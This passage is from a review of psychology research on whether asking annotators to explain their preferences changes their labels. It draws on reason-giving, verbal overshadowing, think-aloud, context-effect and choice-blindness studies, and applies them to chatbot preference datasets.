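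Each woman chose a poster, lived with it and said how she felt about it, so this comparison does not depend on anyone else's taste. Whether she first wrote down her reasons was decided at random. Wilson and colleagues also found that the women who gave reasons had not liked their posters less from the start. Before choosing, they had rated the poster they went on to take slightly higher than the control group had rated theirs. The difference between each woman's highest and lowest ratings was about the same in both groups, so giving reasons did not make their ratings more alike, the way rating every attribute had in the course study.

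Wilson and colleagues think the women went back to their usual way of judging pictures once their reasons had faded from memory. Someone who chooses a cat poster because she can say what is funny about it won't go through her reasons each time she walks past it, so after a few weeks she sees it as she would have if nobody had asked her for reasons.

If this explanation is right, the unhappy women should be those whose reasons led them to choose a humorous poster. The six the experimenter reached did have the lowest average satisfaction (−0.45). But the 14 women who gave reasons and still chose art were also slightly below average (−0.10), which the explanation doesn't account for. Perhaps listing a picture's faults makes them harder to overlook later, whichever picture a person takes home. Wilson and colleagues warn against reading much into these smaller groups, because the women's own choices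 determined which group they were in.

Using later satisfaction to test judgements also favours those made without analysis if people go on to experience the thing without analysing it. This is true of a poster and probably of a chatbot's tone, since few users ask why a reply sounds kind. It is less true of legal advice, because a tenant who acts on Answer B will find out whether the legal steps were right. An annotator who analysed those steps may therefore have predicted the tenant's satisfaction better than one who went by a first impression.

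### When reasons change a preference

The women's notes suggest how the change came about. On average, they gave 1.95 reasons for liking each humorous poster and 0.92 for disliking it, compared with 1.59 and 1.20 for each art poster. But the art posters were far more popular in the control group, so the balance of reasons was a poor guide to how women like these normally felt. Wilson and colleagues conclude that the humorous posters' good points were easier to put into words.

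An assistant also judged how favourable each woman's reasons were towards each poster. These judgements had an average correlation of 0.93 with the ratings the woman gave afterwards. This close match would occur if the women adopted the attitude their reasons implied, but also if they already liked some posters more and wrote reasons to match. The study did not measure what each woman thought before writing, so the evidence that reasons changed anything comes from the difference between the two randomly assigned groups.

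Reasons that agree with a person's first feeling should not change it, even if they are wrong. In an example from Wilson and colleagues, someone who likes a painting says that the colours are nice and still likes it afterwards, though the colours may have had nothing to do with it. Reasons that conflict with the feeling may change it, as when someone is drawn to a Monet but finds it easiest to say that a haystack is a dull subject and that some of the colours are unpleasant. Wilson and colleagues don't expect this to happen with a can opener, because there are few plausible reasons for liking one and they are probably the real ones.

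Analysing reasons may change knowledgeable people's attitudes less because their beliefs about a subject tend to support the same judgement. Someone who knows a lot about politics and likes a candidate can probably list several reasons, most of them favourable. Someone who knows little may think of a mixed set of reasons, and then shift their attitude to match whichever ones happened to come to mind. In an earlier study by Wilson, Kraft and Dunn, people who knew little about politics changed their political attitudes after analysing their reasons, while knowledgeable people did not.

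The poster experiment gave similar but weaker results. Wilson and colleagues divided the women by how many art courses they had taken. Among those with fewer courses, the control group rated the art posters 3.8 points above the humorous ones, while the reasons group rated them half a point below. Among those with more courses, both groups rated the art posters higher, by 2.1 points in the control group and 1.5 in the reasons group. Giving reasons also lowered later satisfaction much more among the women with fewer courses.

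However, the researchers had this information for only 35 women, about nine in each of the four groups. The usual tests of whether knowledge changed the effect were not statistically significant, either for the ratings (p = 0.10) or for later satisfaction (p = 0.14). A test designed for the specific pattern the researchers had predicted was significant for satisfaction. The women's knowledge made no detectable difference to which poster they took. The number of art courses someone has taken is also a rough measure of their knowledge about art.

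These results need not conflict with the fencing experiment, in which describing a sequence helped complete beginners but worsened the memory of recreational fencers. The women had looked at pictures all their lives, so those with little training in art were more like the recreational fencers than the beginners.

### Small samples and missing replications

The jam study had about 25 students in each group and the poster study had 21 or 22. With groups of 25, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations, which psychologists consider large. Smaller effects will usually go undetected, and those that reach significance will tend to look bigger than they are. Van Aert and van Assen (2017) write in *Examining reproducibility in psychology* that a statistically significant result in an original study most probably overestimates the true effect.

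The poster choices leave the size of the effect uncertain. The two groups differed by 32 percentage points, but the counts are compatible with a true difference anywhere from under 10 points to over 50. If two of the eight women in the reasons group who took a humorous poster had taken an art poster instead, the difference would not have been statistically significant at the usual 5% threshold under Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts.

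Another problem is that 95% of the control group chose art posters, so giving reasons would have moved people towards the humorous posters even if it had only made their choices more haphazard. The ratings make this explanation less likely, because they shifted in a consistent direction and the women still had clear favourites. A better test would include a pair in which the less popular poster is also harder to describe. Haphazard choice would move people towards that poster, whereas on Wilson's account giving reasons would move them away from it.

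Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the jam study or the poster study. Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel's video teaches the jam procedure without retesting it. ArtsJournal, a news digest, reports a related experiment in which people chose their favourite of five posters. Those who thought about the choice at length were later less satisfied than those who only looked briefly. This result is consistent with the two studies, but it concerns long thought rather than written reasons.

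The "jam study" that readers may have heard failed to replicate is a different experiment, in which a larger display of jams seemed to make shoppers less keen to buy. Collins discusses it in *Not the jam study again*. A review of similar experiments found an average effect of about zero, but that result has no bearing on whether giving reasons changes a preference.

Jonathan Schooler, who worked on both the jam and the poster study, later described the "decline effect", the tendency of effects to shrink over repeated replications for reasons that scientists do not fully understand (Schooler, 2014). Without replications, we can't tell whether the jam and poster results would shrink as well.

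### Reasons and other kinds of judgement

Wilson and Dunn (2004), in *Self-Knowledge*, review further evidence for Wilson's account. In these studies, analysing reasons made people worse at predicting their own behaviour and made their stated feelings a poorer guide to what they did later. Wilson and colleagues think this happens for the same reason as the regret over the posters: people state an attitude while their reasons are fresh, but act after their usual way of judging has returned. An annotator's label would also be a poorer guide to later behaviour if it recorded an attitude that faded soon after the annotator explained it.

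Wilson and Dunn also cite a study by Halberstadt and Levine in which sports fans who analysed their reasons predicted the results of basketball games less accurately. A game has a winner, so this harm doesn't depend on anyone's taste or on how satisfaction is measured. The study suggests that analysing reasons can make judgements of fact less accurate when people have a lot of experience that they can't easily put into words.

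Thinking about reasons can remove a preference that isn't worth keeping. People tend to like the letters of their own name more than other letters, usually without realising why. According to Wilson and Dunn, this preference disappears when people consider their reasons for liking a letter. Wilson and Dunn present this as deliberation steering people away from their intuitive response. But if annotators preferred an answer for some equally irrelevant feature, a developer would be glad to see that preference disappear.

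*The Why's the Limit* (Sedikides, Horton and Gregg, 2007) found that people overrated themselves less after writing down reasons why they might or might not have certain personality traits, apparently because doing so made them less certain about what they were like. Thinking about the reasons without writing them down did not have this effect. A written explanation may therefore do more than record what an annotator has already thought. The apparent loss of certainty differs from Wilson's research on preferences, in which people who gave reasons were as confident as those who did not.

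Hixon and Swann (1993) found another benefit. Introspection led people to choose an interaction partner who saw them as they saw themselves, rather than one with an overly favourable view of them. The result depended on the kind of introspection and how long it lasted. Wilson and colleagues had their participants introspect only briefly, and accept that more time might change the results. Repetition seems to matter less. In a study by Wilson and Kraft, people who analysed their reasons on four separate occasions changed their attitudes about as much as people who did so once. If annotators respond the same way, the effect would neither wear off quickly nor build up from one comparison to the next.

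Asking people how they feel has different effects from asking them why. Wilson and colleagues report that concentrating on a feeling without explaining it does not disrupt attitudes the way analysing reasons does. In several studies in Wilson and Dunn's review, it even made people's feelings a better guide to their later behaviour. Silvia and Gendolla interpret those findings differently, arguing that focusing on oneself makes people want to act consistently without making them any more aware of what they feel. A developer could still use the distinction by asking annotators how a reply came across before asking what in the text made it seem that way.

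The studies of loss and gain descriptions are also inconclusive about consistency because their results conflict. Martiny-Huenger and colleagues cite work by Takemura in which more thought weakened the effect of the wording, and work by Igou and Bless in which it strengthened the effect.

The kind of judgement people have to make may explain such mixed results. McMackin and Slovic (2000), in *When does explicit justification impair decision making?*, tested this with an intuitive task, judging how much other people would like a set of advertisements, and an analytic one, estimating facts such as the length of the Amazon. Giving reasons made the judgements about advertisements worse and the estimates better. Someone estimating the length of a river can work from the size of the continent, and writing down the steps helps to keep track of them, but judging whether an advertisement is appealing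 has no comparable steps.

*Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition?* describes a trade-off that fits this pattern. Intuitive responses can be biased, but deliberate thought can lead to errors, which become more likely as the task gets harder to analyse. Asking for reasons should therefore help most when intuition is misleading and the analysis is simple, as when an annotator only has to check a date. It should do the most harm when intuition is sound and the analysis is hard, as may be the case when an annotator compares the tone of two long replies.

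A single preference label often combines both kinds of judgement, such as which answer is more accurate and which is kinder. If giving reasons improves one and impairs the other, the average effect across a dataset could be close to zero even if many individual choices changed.

### Choosing what is easy to defend

The women in the poster study thought their notes had been thrown away, whereas annotators usually know that someone may read theirs. In *Choice Based on Reasons*, Itamar Simonson (1989) proposed that people who are unsure what they prefer choose the option supported by the best reasons. He tested this with two patterns in which adding an option changes how people choose between the others.

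The attraction effect occurs when people choose an option more often because a new option is clearly worse than it but not clearly worse than the others. Suppose that annotators are choosing between the kind Answer A and the thorough Answer B, and the developer adds Answer C, a copy of B with one legal step missing and a confusing last paragraph. Hardly anyone should want C, but it gives annotators a new reason for choosing B, because B is better than C in every respect. A gains no such reason, because it is kinder than C but less thorough. As a result, more people choose B than when C was absent.

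The usual model of preferences cannot produce this result. When there are more than two answers, the Bradley–Terry model has a natural extension, in which an answer's share of the picks depends on its own score and the sum over all the answers:

P(A) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B) + exp(r_C))

With the scores from the earlier example, 2 for A and 1 for B, A gets 73% of the picks and B gets 27% when they are the only two answers. Adding C with a score of 0.5 changes the shares to 63% for A, 23% for B and 14% for C. A and B both lose picks, but A still gets about 2.7 times as many as B. Under this model, a new answer can never raise B's share. If adding C did raise B's share, for example to 35%, a reward model trained on those picks would score B higher even though B itself had not changed.

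In the compromise effect, an option gains support when it becomes the middle one. Suppose one answer has 50 words and another has 150. Annotators who care about brevity can choose the first, and those who care about detail the second. When a 400-word answer is added, the 150-word answer becomes the compromise. An annotator can now defend it as detailed enough without being too long, and it gains support relative to the shortest answer, although neither answer has changed.

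Simonson found both effects in people's choices among products, and both tended to be stronger among people who expected to justify their decisions to others. Decisions were also more elaborate and difficult when people chose the compromise option or the option that was better than its neighbour in every respect. Carelessness is therefore a poor explanation for these effects, and we shouldn't expect more careful annotators to avoid them.

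Neither effect can arise within a single comparison of two answers, the format of most preference datasets. They are a greater risk in projects like Community Alignment, whose annotators chose among four answers and often explained their choice. Developers of such datasets could check for the attraction effect by showing some annotators the same two answers with and without a third that is inferior to one of them. If the third answer has more influence on annotators' choices when they are asked for reasons, the request is changing the labels in a way that has little to do with the quality of the answers.

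### When accountability improves judgement

Expecting to justify a judgement can also make people think harder. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews the research and concludes that accountability is most likely to produce careful, self-critical thought when people learn of it before they form an opinion, don't know what the audience thinks, and believe that the audience is well informed, wants accurate answers and has a legitimate reason for asking. It also helps if the audience is interested in how they reached the judgement rather than in how things turned out.

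People tend to defend a choice they have already made, so an annotator who learns only after choosing that reasons are required will probably look for arguments in favour of that choice. Annotators who know beforehand are better placed to consider objections, but there is also more chance that the request will change their label.

When people know their audience's views, it is easiest to agree with them. Guidelines, examples of good labels and returned work often give annotators some idea of what a reviewer wants. Conforming may do little harm if the developer wants annotators to apply the designers' judgement, but it defeats the purpose if they are supposed to report their own preferences. The label is the same whether annotators have come to share the reviewer's view or are only pretending to.

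Annotators are accountable for the outcome when a reviewer checks each label against a gold label, and for the process when the reviewer accepts either choice but checks that the explanation refers to what the two answers contain. Lerner and Tetlock's conclusions favour accountability for the process, but later experiments have not always found that it makes judgements more accurate.

Even under good conditions, accountability corrects only the errors that people make through lack of effort and know enough to avoid. An annotator who would otherwise skim Answer B may read it properly if they expect a reviewer to ask about it. But an annotator who knows no tenancy law won't be able to tell whether the advice is correct, even with more effort.

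Accountability makes errors worse when the mistaken choice is easier to justify, as in Simonson's experiments. It can also make people give weight to information they should ignore. When people predict a student's grades from a useful fact, such as how many hours the student works each week, adding irrelevant details about the student's life makes their predictions less extreme. Accountability strengthens this "dilution effect" because people who have to explain themselves try to take everything into account. Something similar happened to the students who rated every piece of information about their courses. Annotators who feel they must mention every feature of two answers could end up seeing less difference between a good answer and a bad one.

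De Neys and Raoelison (2025), in *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition*, gave people descriptions of someone who reasons quickly and intuitively or slowly and carefully. Some descriptions also mentioned how accurate the person's answers were. Participants rated the careful reasoners as smarter and more trustworthy, even when accuracy was taken into account, and ChatGPT 3.5 and 4 showed the same preference. The descriptions concerned complex reasoning problems, and De Neys and Raoelison note that people may prefer intuition for subjective choices, such as whom to date. But if reviewers carry this preference over to reading annotators' explanations, they may approve a poor label with a careful explanation more readily than a good label explained only as "just sounds kinder". Annotators who notice this would have a reason to pick the answer they can write more about.

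## Meta-analyses and multi-laboratory replications on putting thoughts into words

The jam and poster studies directly tested whether giving reasons changes preferences, but they were small. Researchers have collected far more data on related requests, such as asking people to think aloud, explain a solution, describe a face or think carefully before choosing. These results are more reliable, but most of the tasks are less like annotation.

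### Thinking aloud and explaining

Ericsson and Simon predicted in 1980 that explaining thoughts changes them and thinking aloud does not. At the time, only a handful of experiments had compared thinking aloud with silence. Fox, Ericsson and Best tested the prediction in 2011 with a meta-analysis of 94 studies and nearly 3,500 participants. Each study compared people who spoke during a task with people who did it silently.

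The correlation between thinking aloud and performance was −0.03. With groups of equal size, that is a difference of about 0.06 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. The result was the same after the researchers allowed for differences between visual and non-visual tasks. But people who had to describe or explain their thoughts and actions performed better on average than people who worked in silence. All the procedures tended to slow people down.

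Explaining does change thinking, but in these tasks it mostly helped. Extra time is unlikely to be the whole reason, because thinking aloud also took longer and brought no improvement. Similarly, in research on learning, prompting learners to explain material to themselves improved their results by an average of 0.55 standard deviations across 69 comparisons. That would move an average learner to about the 71st percentile of a group without prompts.

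An annotator's written reason is an explanation, so the near-zero effect of thinking aloud is not evidence that a text box for reasons is harmless. Ali and Peebles (2013), in *Reactivity effects of concurrent verbalisation during a graph comprehension task*, point out that asking people why they prefer one painting to another also requires an explanation.

### Exceptions to the average

An average effect near zero can hide larger effects in particular groups or tasks. *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* (Double and Birney, 2019) describes an experiment in which Fox and Charness had people think aloud during Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of reasoning with visual patterns. Older adults gained the equivalent of 11 IQ points, while younger adults showed no such gain. Thinking aloud had no effect on several other tasks, including mental multiplication. Fox and Charness suspected that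 talking helped older people ignore irrelevant information, but found no evidence for this.

Even asking for a rating can change performance. In Double and Birney's own experiments, students did better on the same test when they rated their confidence after each item. Among older adults, the ratings helped people who were confident in their reasoning and hurt those who were not, even after the researchers controlled for ability. The effect was weaker when the question used the word "likely" instead of "confident". Many preference datasets similarly ask annotators how strongly they prefer an answer, so the remaining questions could still affect the judgement if the text box were removed.

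Ali and Peebles found that thinking aloud could also impair performance. They gave 60 students six line graphs, each showing how two things affected a third, such as how plant density and nitrogen affected maize yield. Students who studied the graphs silently before explaining them to the experimenter interpreted more of them correctly than students who thought aloud while studying them. Two other groups also thought aloud, one without the experimenter in the room and one with a summary at the end. Their results were closer to the ordinary think-aloud group's than to the silent group's, so the experimenter's presence and the chance to summarise probably don't explain the difference.

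The graphs stayed in view the whole time, as the two answers usually do on an annotator's screen, so talking can apparently interfere with a task even when people do not have to rely on memory. But each group had only 15 students, and writing may work differently from speaking. In an earlier study, Ali and Peebles found that written interpretations of graphs were more accurate and detailed than spoken ones.

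Thinking aloud can also make it harder to solve puzzles that require a sudden change of perspective, although studies do not always find this effect. *Progressing the Development of a Collaborative Metareasoning Framework* attributes it to people shifting their attention to obvious features that are easy to talk about but irrelevant to the solution. Wilson's explanation of how giving reasons changes preferences is similar.

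In what they describe as the largest think-aloud experiment so far, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025, *Scaling up the think-aloud method*) found that thinking aloud slowed people down but changed little else. They had 640 people think aloud while playing the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers to make 24, and another 60 play without being asked to talk. Those who thought aloud solved 49% of the problems, compared with 53% for the others, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.067). They also took longer, averaging 125.1 seconds per problem compared with 117.7. Both groups tended to find the same problems hard, which suggests that thinking aloud did not greatly change how people solved them.

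The comparison is less precise than one would expect from 700 participants. The silent group worked on only three of the 20 sets of problems, and at most 96 of the people who thought aloud had the same sets. The researchers also discarded many recordings in which people said nothing relevant, and they could not filter the silent group in the same way. *Discrepancy between performance and feedback affects mathematics student teachers' self-efficacy* (2025), a smaller comparison, found no significant effect of thinking aloud on student teachers' performance or self-assessment, but it compared participants from two separate studies, who may have differed in other ways.

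### Describing a face

The evidence that putting thoughts into words can do harm is strongest for verbal overshadowing, although later studies found smaller effects than the original bank robbery experiment. *A meta-analysis of the verbal overshadowing effect in face identification* (Meissner and Brigham, 2001) combined 29 comparisons with 2,018 participants and found a small but statistically significant impairment.

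Many laboratories then repeated the experiment for the *Registered Replication Report* (2014), using a plan registered in advance. The control group listed American states and their capitals instead of describing the robber.

The organisers meant to repeat Schooler and Engstler-Schooler's first experiment, in which participants did an unrelated task for 20 minutes before writing the description. Zwaan, a psychologist whose laboratory took part, explains that an error in the instructions put the description before the unrelated task. The laboratories therefore repeated the original paper's fourth experiment instead. The organisers arranged a second set of replications with the intended order. The Association for Psychological Science's announcement, *First-of-Its-Kind Registered Replication Report Examines Verbal Overshadowing Effect*, gives the number of laboratories in each set.

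| Order after the video | Laboratories | Original drop in correct identifications | Drop in the replications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description, 20-minute task, line-up | 31 | 22 points | 4 points |
| 20-minute task, description, line-up | 22 | 25 points | 16 points |

The effect is real, but it depends heavily on timing. In the first set of replications, no laboratory's result was precise enough on its own to rule out zero, but the combined data showed a small drop. Counting how many laboratories found a significant effect would have suggested that the experiment had failed to replicate.

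The error also makes the effect of timing hard to interpret, because changing the order altered both the delay between the video and the description and the delay between the description and the line-up. Zwaan notes that either change, or both together, could explain the difference. An annotator who writes a reason before choosing usually writes it soon after reading the answers, as in the first version, but also chooses soon after writing, as in the second. Neither version shows how large an effect to expect in that case.

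Correct identifications may also drop because people become more reluctant to pick anyone, rather than because their memories get worse. Suppose that 60% of witnesses pick the robber when he is in the line-up, and 30% pick an innocent suspect when he isn't. If describing the robber changes these figures to 50% and 20%, witnesses have mainly become more cautious. If it changes them to 50% and 40%, they have become worse at telling the guilty from the innocent. The replications included the robber in every line-up, so they could not separate the two explanations.

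Later researchers used some line-ups without the robber and reached different conclusions. *Lineup identification in young and older witnesses* (Holdstock, Dalton and colleagues, 2022) discusses a 2018 experiment by Wilson and colleagues (not the Wilson of the jam study). In that experiment, describing the robber made people worse at telling guilty from innocent suspects, but only when they wrote the description after a 20-minute delay. The delayed descriptions contained fewer details that set the robber apart and more that fitted everyone in the line-up.

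Holdstock and colleagues used the same delayed procedure with about 1,000 people aged 18 to 30 and 1,000 aged 60 or over. Describing the criminal again lowered correct identifications in both age groups, but this time the results pointed to greater caution rather than poorer discrimination. A cautious witness can decline to pick anyone, but many annotators have to pick an answer. If writing reasons made annotators more cautious, they might record more ties or weaker preferences where the form allows it, without switching to the other answer.

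Overshadowing may also depend on mental imagery. Monzel, Handlogten and Reuter (2024), in *No verbal overshadowing in aphantasia*, found the effect in a comparison group of 70 people but not in 61 people who lack mental imagery. If the effect requires mental imagery, describing a written answer may interfere less than describing a face. But the two groups may have differed in other ways, and the experiment did not test judgements of text.

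### Skill at perceiving and skill at describing

In the fencing experiment, describing a sequence hurt only the recreational fencers, who were probably better at seeing the movements than at talking about them. Defrasne Ait-Said and colleagues compare this with Melcher and Schooler's wine experiment, in which describing a wine made amateur drinkers worse at recognising it but had no significant effect on novices or connoisseurs. The amateurs could apparently taste differences they had not learned to describe.

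People who drink a lot of wine may differ from beginners in many ways besides skill, so Melcher and Schooler ran another experiment in which they taught people about mushrooms. Some practised sorting photographs quickly, while others heard a lecture on the parts and visible features of mushrooms. Describing a mushroom then made recognition worse for those who had practised with photographs and better for those who had heard the lecture. Verbal training therefore seems to change the effect of describing something.

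Guidelines that teach annotators a vocabulary for tone might similarly make explanations less disruptive. This is a guess, because recognising a mushroom has a correct answer, while people may never agree on which tone is right. Learning the vocabulary could also change what annotators value, for instance if they start to reward every feature they can name.

Repeated practice may also reduce the harm. Defrasne Ait-Said and colleagues mention earlier studies in which the negative effect of describing something declined over successive trials. Their own recreational fencers showed a slight trend in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant. The effect on an annotator might therefore be smaller after several hundred comparisons than in the first few. However, preferences may not follow this pattern, since Wilson and Kraft found that attitudes still shifted after people repeatedly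 analysed their reasons.

### Deliberation and distraction

Large tests have provided little support for a broader claim about thinking too much. Dijksterhuis and colleagues argued in 2006 that people make complex choices better after a few minutes of distraction than after careful thought. They explained this by proposing that unconscious thought can handle more information than conscious thought.

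In the usual experiment, participants read 12 facts about each of four cars, one at a time. They then spend three minutes thinking about the cars or doing a word-search puzzle before choosing a car. The researchers treat the car with the most good features as the correct choice. In six experiments by supporters of the theory, 62% of the distracted participants chose correctly, compared with 31% of those who deliberated.

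Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues (2015), in *On making the right choice*, tested the claim with 399 students, under conditions that its supporters had identified as favourable. Each student made one choice after deliberation and another after distraction. They chose correctly 58.2% of the time after deliberation and 61.9% after distraction, a difference that was not statistically significant. For first choices alone, the figures were 55.6% and 55.2%. The researchers calculated that this result should raise the odds of there being no effect, relative to the effect that earlier experiments predicted, by a factor of about eight.

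Nieuwenstein and colleagues also combined 61 results from published experiments. Distraction had an average advantage of 0.15 standard deviations, but the significant results in its favour came from small studies. After a correction for results that appeared to be missing from the literature, the advantage fell to 0.018, which is indistinguishable from zero. Such corrections rely on assumptions about unpublished results, but the large experiment supports the same conclusion.

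This does not refute Timothy Wilson's narrower claim that giving reasons can distort a preference. The deliberating students in the large experiment thought silently, and nobody had to give reasons. Wilson's account also requires people to neglect something important because it is hard to put into words. That could not happen in this experiment, because the relevant features came as written statements with equal weight in the scoring. Nieuwenstein and colleagues also excluded from their meta-analysis eight experiments that measured how satisfied people were with a choice weeks later, as Wilson did in the poster study.

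Still, the failure weakens the case for Wilson's claim. If careful thought generally spoiled complex choices, it would be less surprising if written reasons did too. Many of the experiments that favoured distraction were also about the same size as the jam and poster studies. Their results didn't hold up, which is a reason to test the jam and poster findings in larger studies.

Nieuwenstein and colleagues suggest that people made up their minds while reading about the cars. Students who could deliberate for as long as they liked stopped after 23 seconds on average, and those who took longer did not choose significantly better. If annotators also decide while they read, asking for reasons may only prompt them to look for arguments for the answer they already prefer. The label would then stay the same, and the written reason might not describe how they chose it.

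### Applying these results to annotation

Solving a puzzle, recognising a robber and choosing the car with the most good features all have a correct answer. Part of an annotator's work does too, such as noticing that a reply gives the wrong date. But almost none of these experiments asked people which of two texts they preferred.

Research on reading uses material more like the text annotators judge. *Using think-aloud methods to investigate inter- and intra-individual differences in reading processes* (van den Broek, 2026) describes studies in which people read a text and say what they are thinking after each sentence. This mainly reveals processes that readers are aware of, not the associations a text sets off automatically. Children in these studies seldom commented on a text's quality or on how it made them feel. They were reading to understand, so annotators might make such comments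 more often. Even so, asking annotators to explain why a reply feels cold may require them to put into words something they would normally leave unspoken.

Incomplete reports can still be useful. *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior* (2026) compares computer-generated models of how people make decisions. Models based on both choices and think-aloud records made better predictions than models based on choices alone, and explained the decisions differently. This is evidence that people's words can provide information that their choices don't, but the study concerns thoughts spoken during a task rather than reasons written to justify a preference.

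These results do support treating a request for reasons as a change to the task. It will probably take annotators extra time, and labels collected with and without reasons may not be interchangeable. Explaining will probably also help when annotators have to check facts or calculations, because the tasks in which explaining improved performance often involved similar work.

The idea that explaining a preference harms judgements of warmth or style is more speculative. It is plausible for annotators who can sense a difference they can't describe, but the best evidence comes from people trying to recognise a face they can no longer see, so the 16-point drop in that experiment can't be used to estimate how many preference labels would change.

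## Experiments on reasons given after a choice

An unexpected request for a reason can't change a label that has already been saved. But the reason may be wrong, and writing it may affect the annotator's later choices. Psychologists have studied both possibilities by tricking people into explaining choices they never made.

### Swapping the chosen option

*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) introduced a way to identify individual explanations that could not be true, which Nisbett and Wilson's stockings study could not do. In each of 15 rounds, an experimenter held up photographs of two women, and the participant pointed to the more attractive face. The experimenter then laid the photographs face down and slid one across the table. In six of the rounds, the participant had to pick up the photograph and explain the choice. In three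 of those six, the experimenter had used a card trick to hand over the rejected face.

Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Including swaps they reported in an interview afterwards brings the total to no more than 26%. They noticed more when they had unlimited time to choose, but they noticed swaps between dissimilar faces no more often than swaps between similar ones. Johansson and colleagues call this failure "choice blindness". Of the people who missed every swap, 84% believed they would have spotted such a trick.

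Explanations of swapped choices were about as long, detailed, emotional and confident as explanations of real ones. Some mentioned a feature that only the swapped face had, such as dark hair when the participant had chosen a blonde. This is confabulation, a sincere account that does not describe what caused the choice. Other participants praised a smile while holding a photograph of a solemn woman, so they must have been describing the woman they originally chose, though her smile may not have been why they chose her.

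Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that explanations of real choices are often confabulations too, because they look so much like explanations of choices people didn't make. The similarity is weak evidence for this. People can give wrong dates as confidently as right ones, but that doesn't make the right ones less accurate. The similarity does show that a reader can't tell whether an explanation is true from how confident or detailed it sounds.

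The effect also occurs outside the laboratory. In *Magic at the marketplace* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2010), 180 shoppers in a Swedish supermarket compared two jams and two teas. Each jar had a hidden compartment at the other end, so an experimenter could turn it over and give a shopper the rejected sample to taste or smell again. Shoppers noticed about 14% of the swaps immediately. The share rose to about a third when the researchers included later reports and cases where shoppers only remarked that the sample seemed different the second time. Even with cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam, shoppers immediately noticed no more than a fifth of the swaps.

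Perhaps some shoppers noticed the swap and were too polite to say so. Hall and colleagues reply that they explained the trick before asking a final time whether anyone had noticed, which should have encouraged people to claim that they had. Shoppers who missed a swap were also as confident in their choice as shoppers whose jars had not been turned over. But one result suggests that willingness to speak up matters. Shoppers who expected to take their chosen tea home as a gift reported 19.6% of the swaps, compared with 46.3% among the others, though there was no such difference for jam. Hall and colleagues had expected the gift to make people more attentive. They suggest that it either made people more reluctant to complain or removed a tendency to overstate what they had noticed.

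Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2023), in *The right face at the wrong place*, made it easier for participants to object to a swapped choice. Their 80 participants chose faces on a computer, then ticked the feature that had mattered most to them. The same screen had a button marked "I actually prefer the other face". When the computer swapped the faces, participants still accepted the wrong one 77% of the time.

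Participants were much more suspicious when the computer dragged the mouse cursor to the face they didn't want, and accepted that face only 27% of the time. When the computer dragged the cursor to the wrong place but then showed the face they had wanted, they rejected their preferred face 59% of the time. People seem to work out what they chose partly from whether the movement felt right. An annotator who has clicked normally may therefore trust whatever the next page displays as their choice.

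### Swapped chatbot answers

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, adapted the procedure to the work annotators do. Fifty crowdworkers each compared 20 pairs of chatbot replies from the dataset that Bai and colleagues collected at Anthropic. After ten of the picks, a new page showed one reply under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a reason. On four of these pages, Wu showed the reply the participant had rejected. The page did not show the other reply or say whether the participant had picked A or B.

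Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected. Thirty-nine of the 50 participants missed all four of their swaps. Wu then compared each written reason with the two replies to see which reply it described.

| What the reason described | Number of reasons | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The swap itself | 18 | 9% | "This is not the answer I selected" |
| The reply the participant had picked | 69 | 34.5% | Praise for details about Columbus's plans, which only the original reply contained |
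| The swapped reply | 42 | 21% | Praise for a clear list of steps, which only the swapped reply contained |
| Neither in particular | 71 | 35.5% | "Good response. I like it" |

In one comparison, the user asked why people refer to Lucifer as the "morning star". The participant picked a reply explaining that people associated the planet Venus, which shines in the morning sky, with the Devil. The swapped reply claimed that Lucifer is a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. The participant justified the swapped reply as "specific and accurate information" and cited the claim about brightness. They apparently accepted the factually wrong reply and took their reason from it.

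The 91% figure is the share of reasons that did not mention a swap, not the share of people who made up a reason. Of these 182 reasons, 42 (23%) clearly came from the wrong reply, and 69 (38%) matched the reply the participant had actually picked. Some of these 69 participants may have written from memory without reading the new page closely. The other 71 reasons were too vague to count as evidence either way. They are also of little use to a developer, since a reason like "I like it" adds nothing to the label.

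AI models sorted the reasons, and Wu checked their classifications by hand. A second round of AI raters moved 13 reasons out of the group that matched the swapped reply. Deciding which reply a reason matches is harder than deciding whether a participant objected, because two replies to the same request often overlap. Wu acknowledges that having people sort some of the reasons independently would give more confidence in the result.

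Some participants may have noticed more than they wrote. In total, 40% showed some awareness of the swap, counting those who described something like it in a questionnaire afterwards. Nine people described the manipulation in the questionnaire but had never objected during the task. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) reports a similar result with faces swapped on a computer. Of 32 participants, 12 reported a swap at the time, and another 12 mentioned the problem when asked about the task later. Taya and colleagues warn that some of these later reports may have been guesses.

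Wu also cites pupil measurements by Grassi and colleagues (2025), which suggest that people sometimes detect a swap without reporting it. In Wu's view this makes no difference to a developer, who records only labels. It does matter for judging the reasons, because counting objections does not distinguish confabulation, where participants believe they made the choice shown, from compliance, where they suspect a mistake but write something agreeable to get to the next page.

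### Whether the swaps show that labels are wrong

Wu recorded each pick before making the swap, so none of the 200 swaps changed the label for that comparison. Developers do not normally swap answers, so 91% is not an estimate of how many labels in a real dataset are wrong.

Wu also argues, like Ghafouri and colleagues, that annotators construct preferences while answering, but the swaps are only indirect evidence for this. The experiment tested annotators' memory for their choices, not the quality of those choices, and a person can have a good reason for picking a reply and forget it a few seconds later.

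Wu's participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, which Wu takes as a sign that many labels may be unstable. But people who disagree with one another can each still make the same choices when asked again. Measuring stability requires asking the same people to judge the same pairs twice, which Wu leaves to future research. The experiment also had no group that chose without being asked for reasons, so it can't show whether expecting to give reasons changed anyone's choices.

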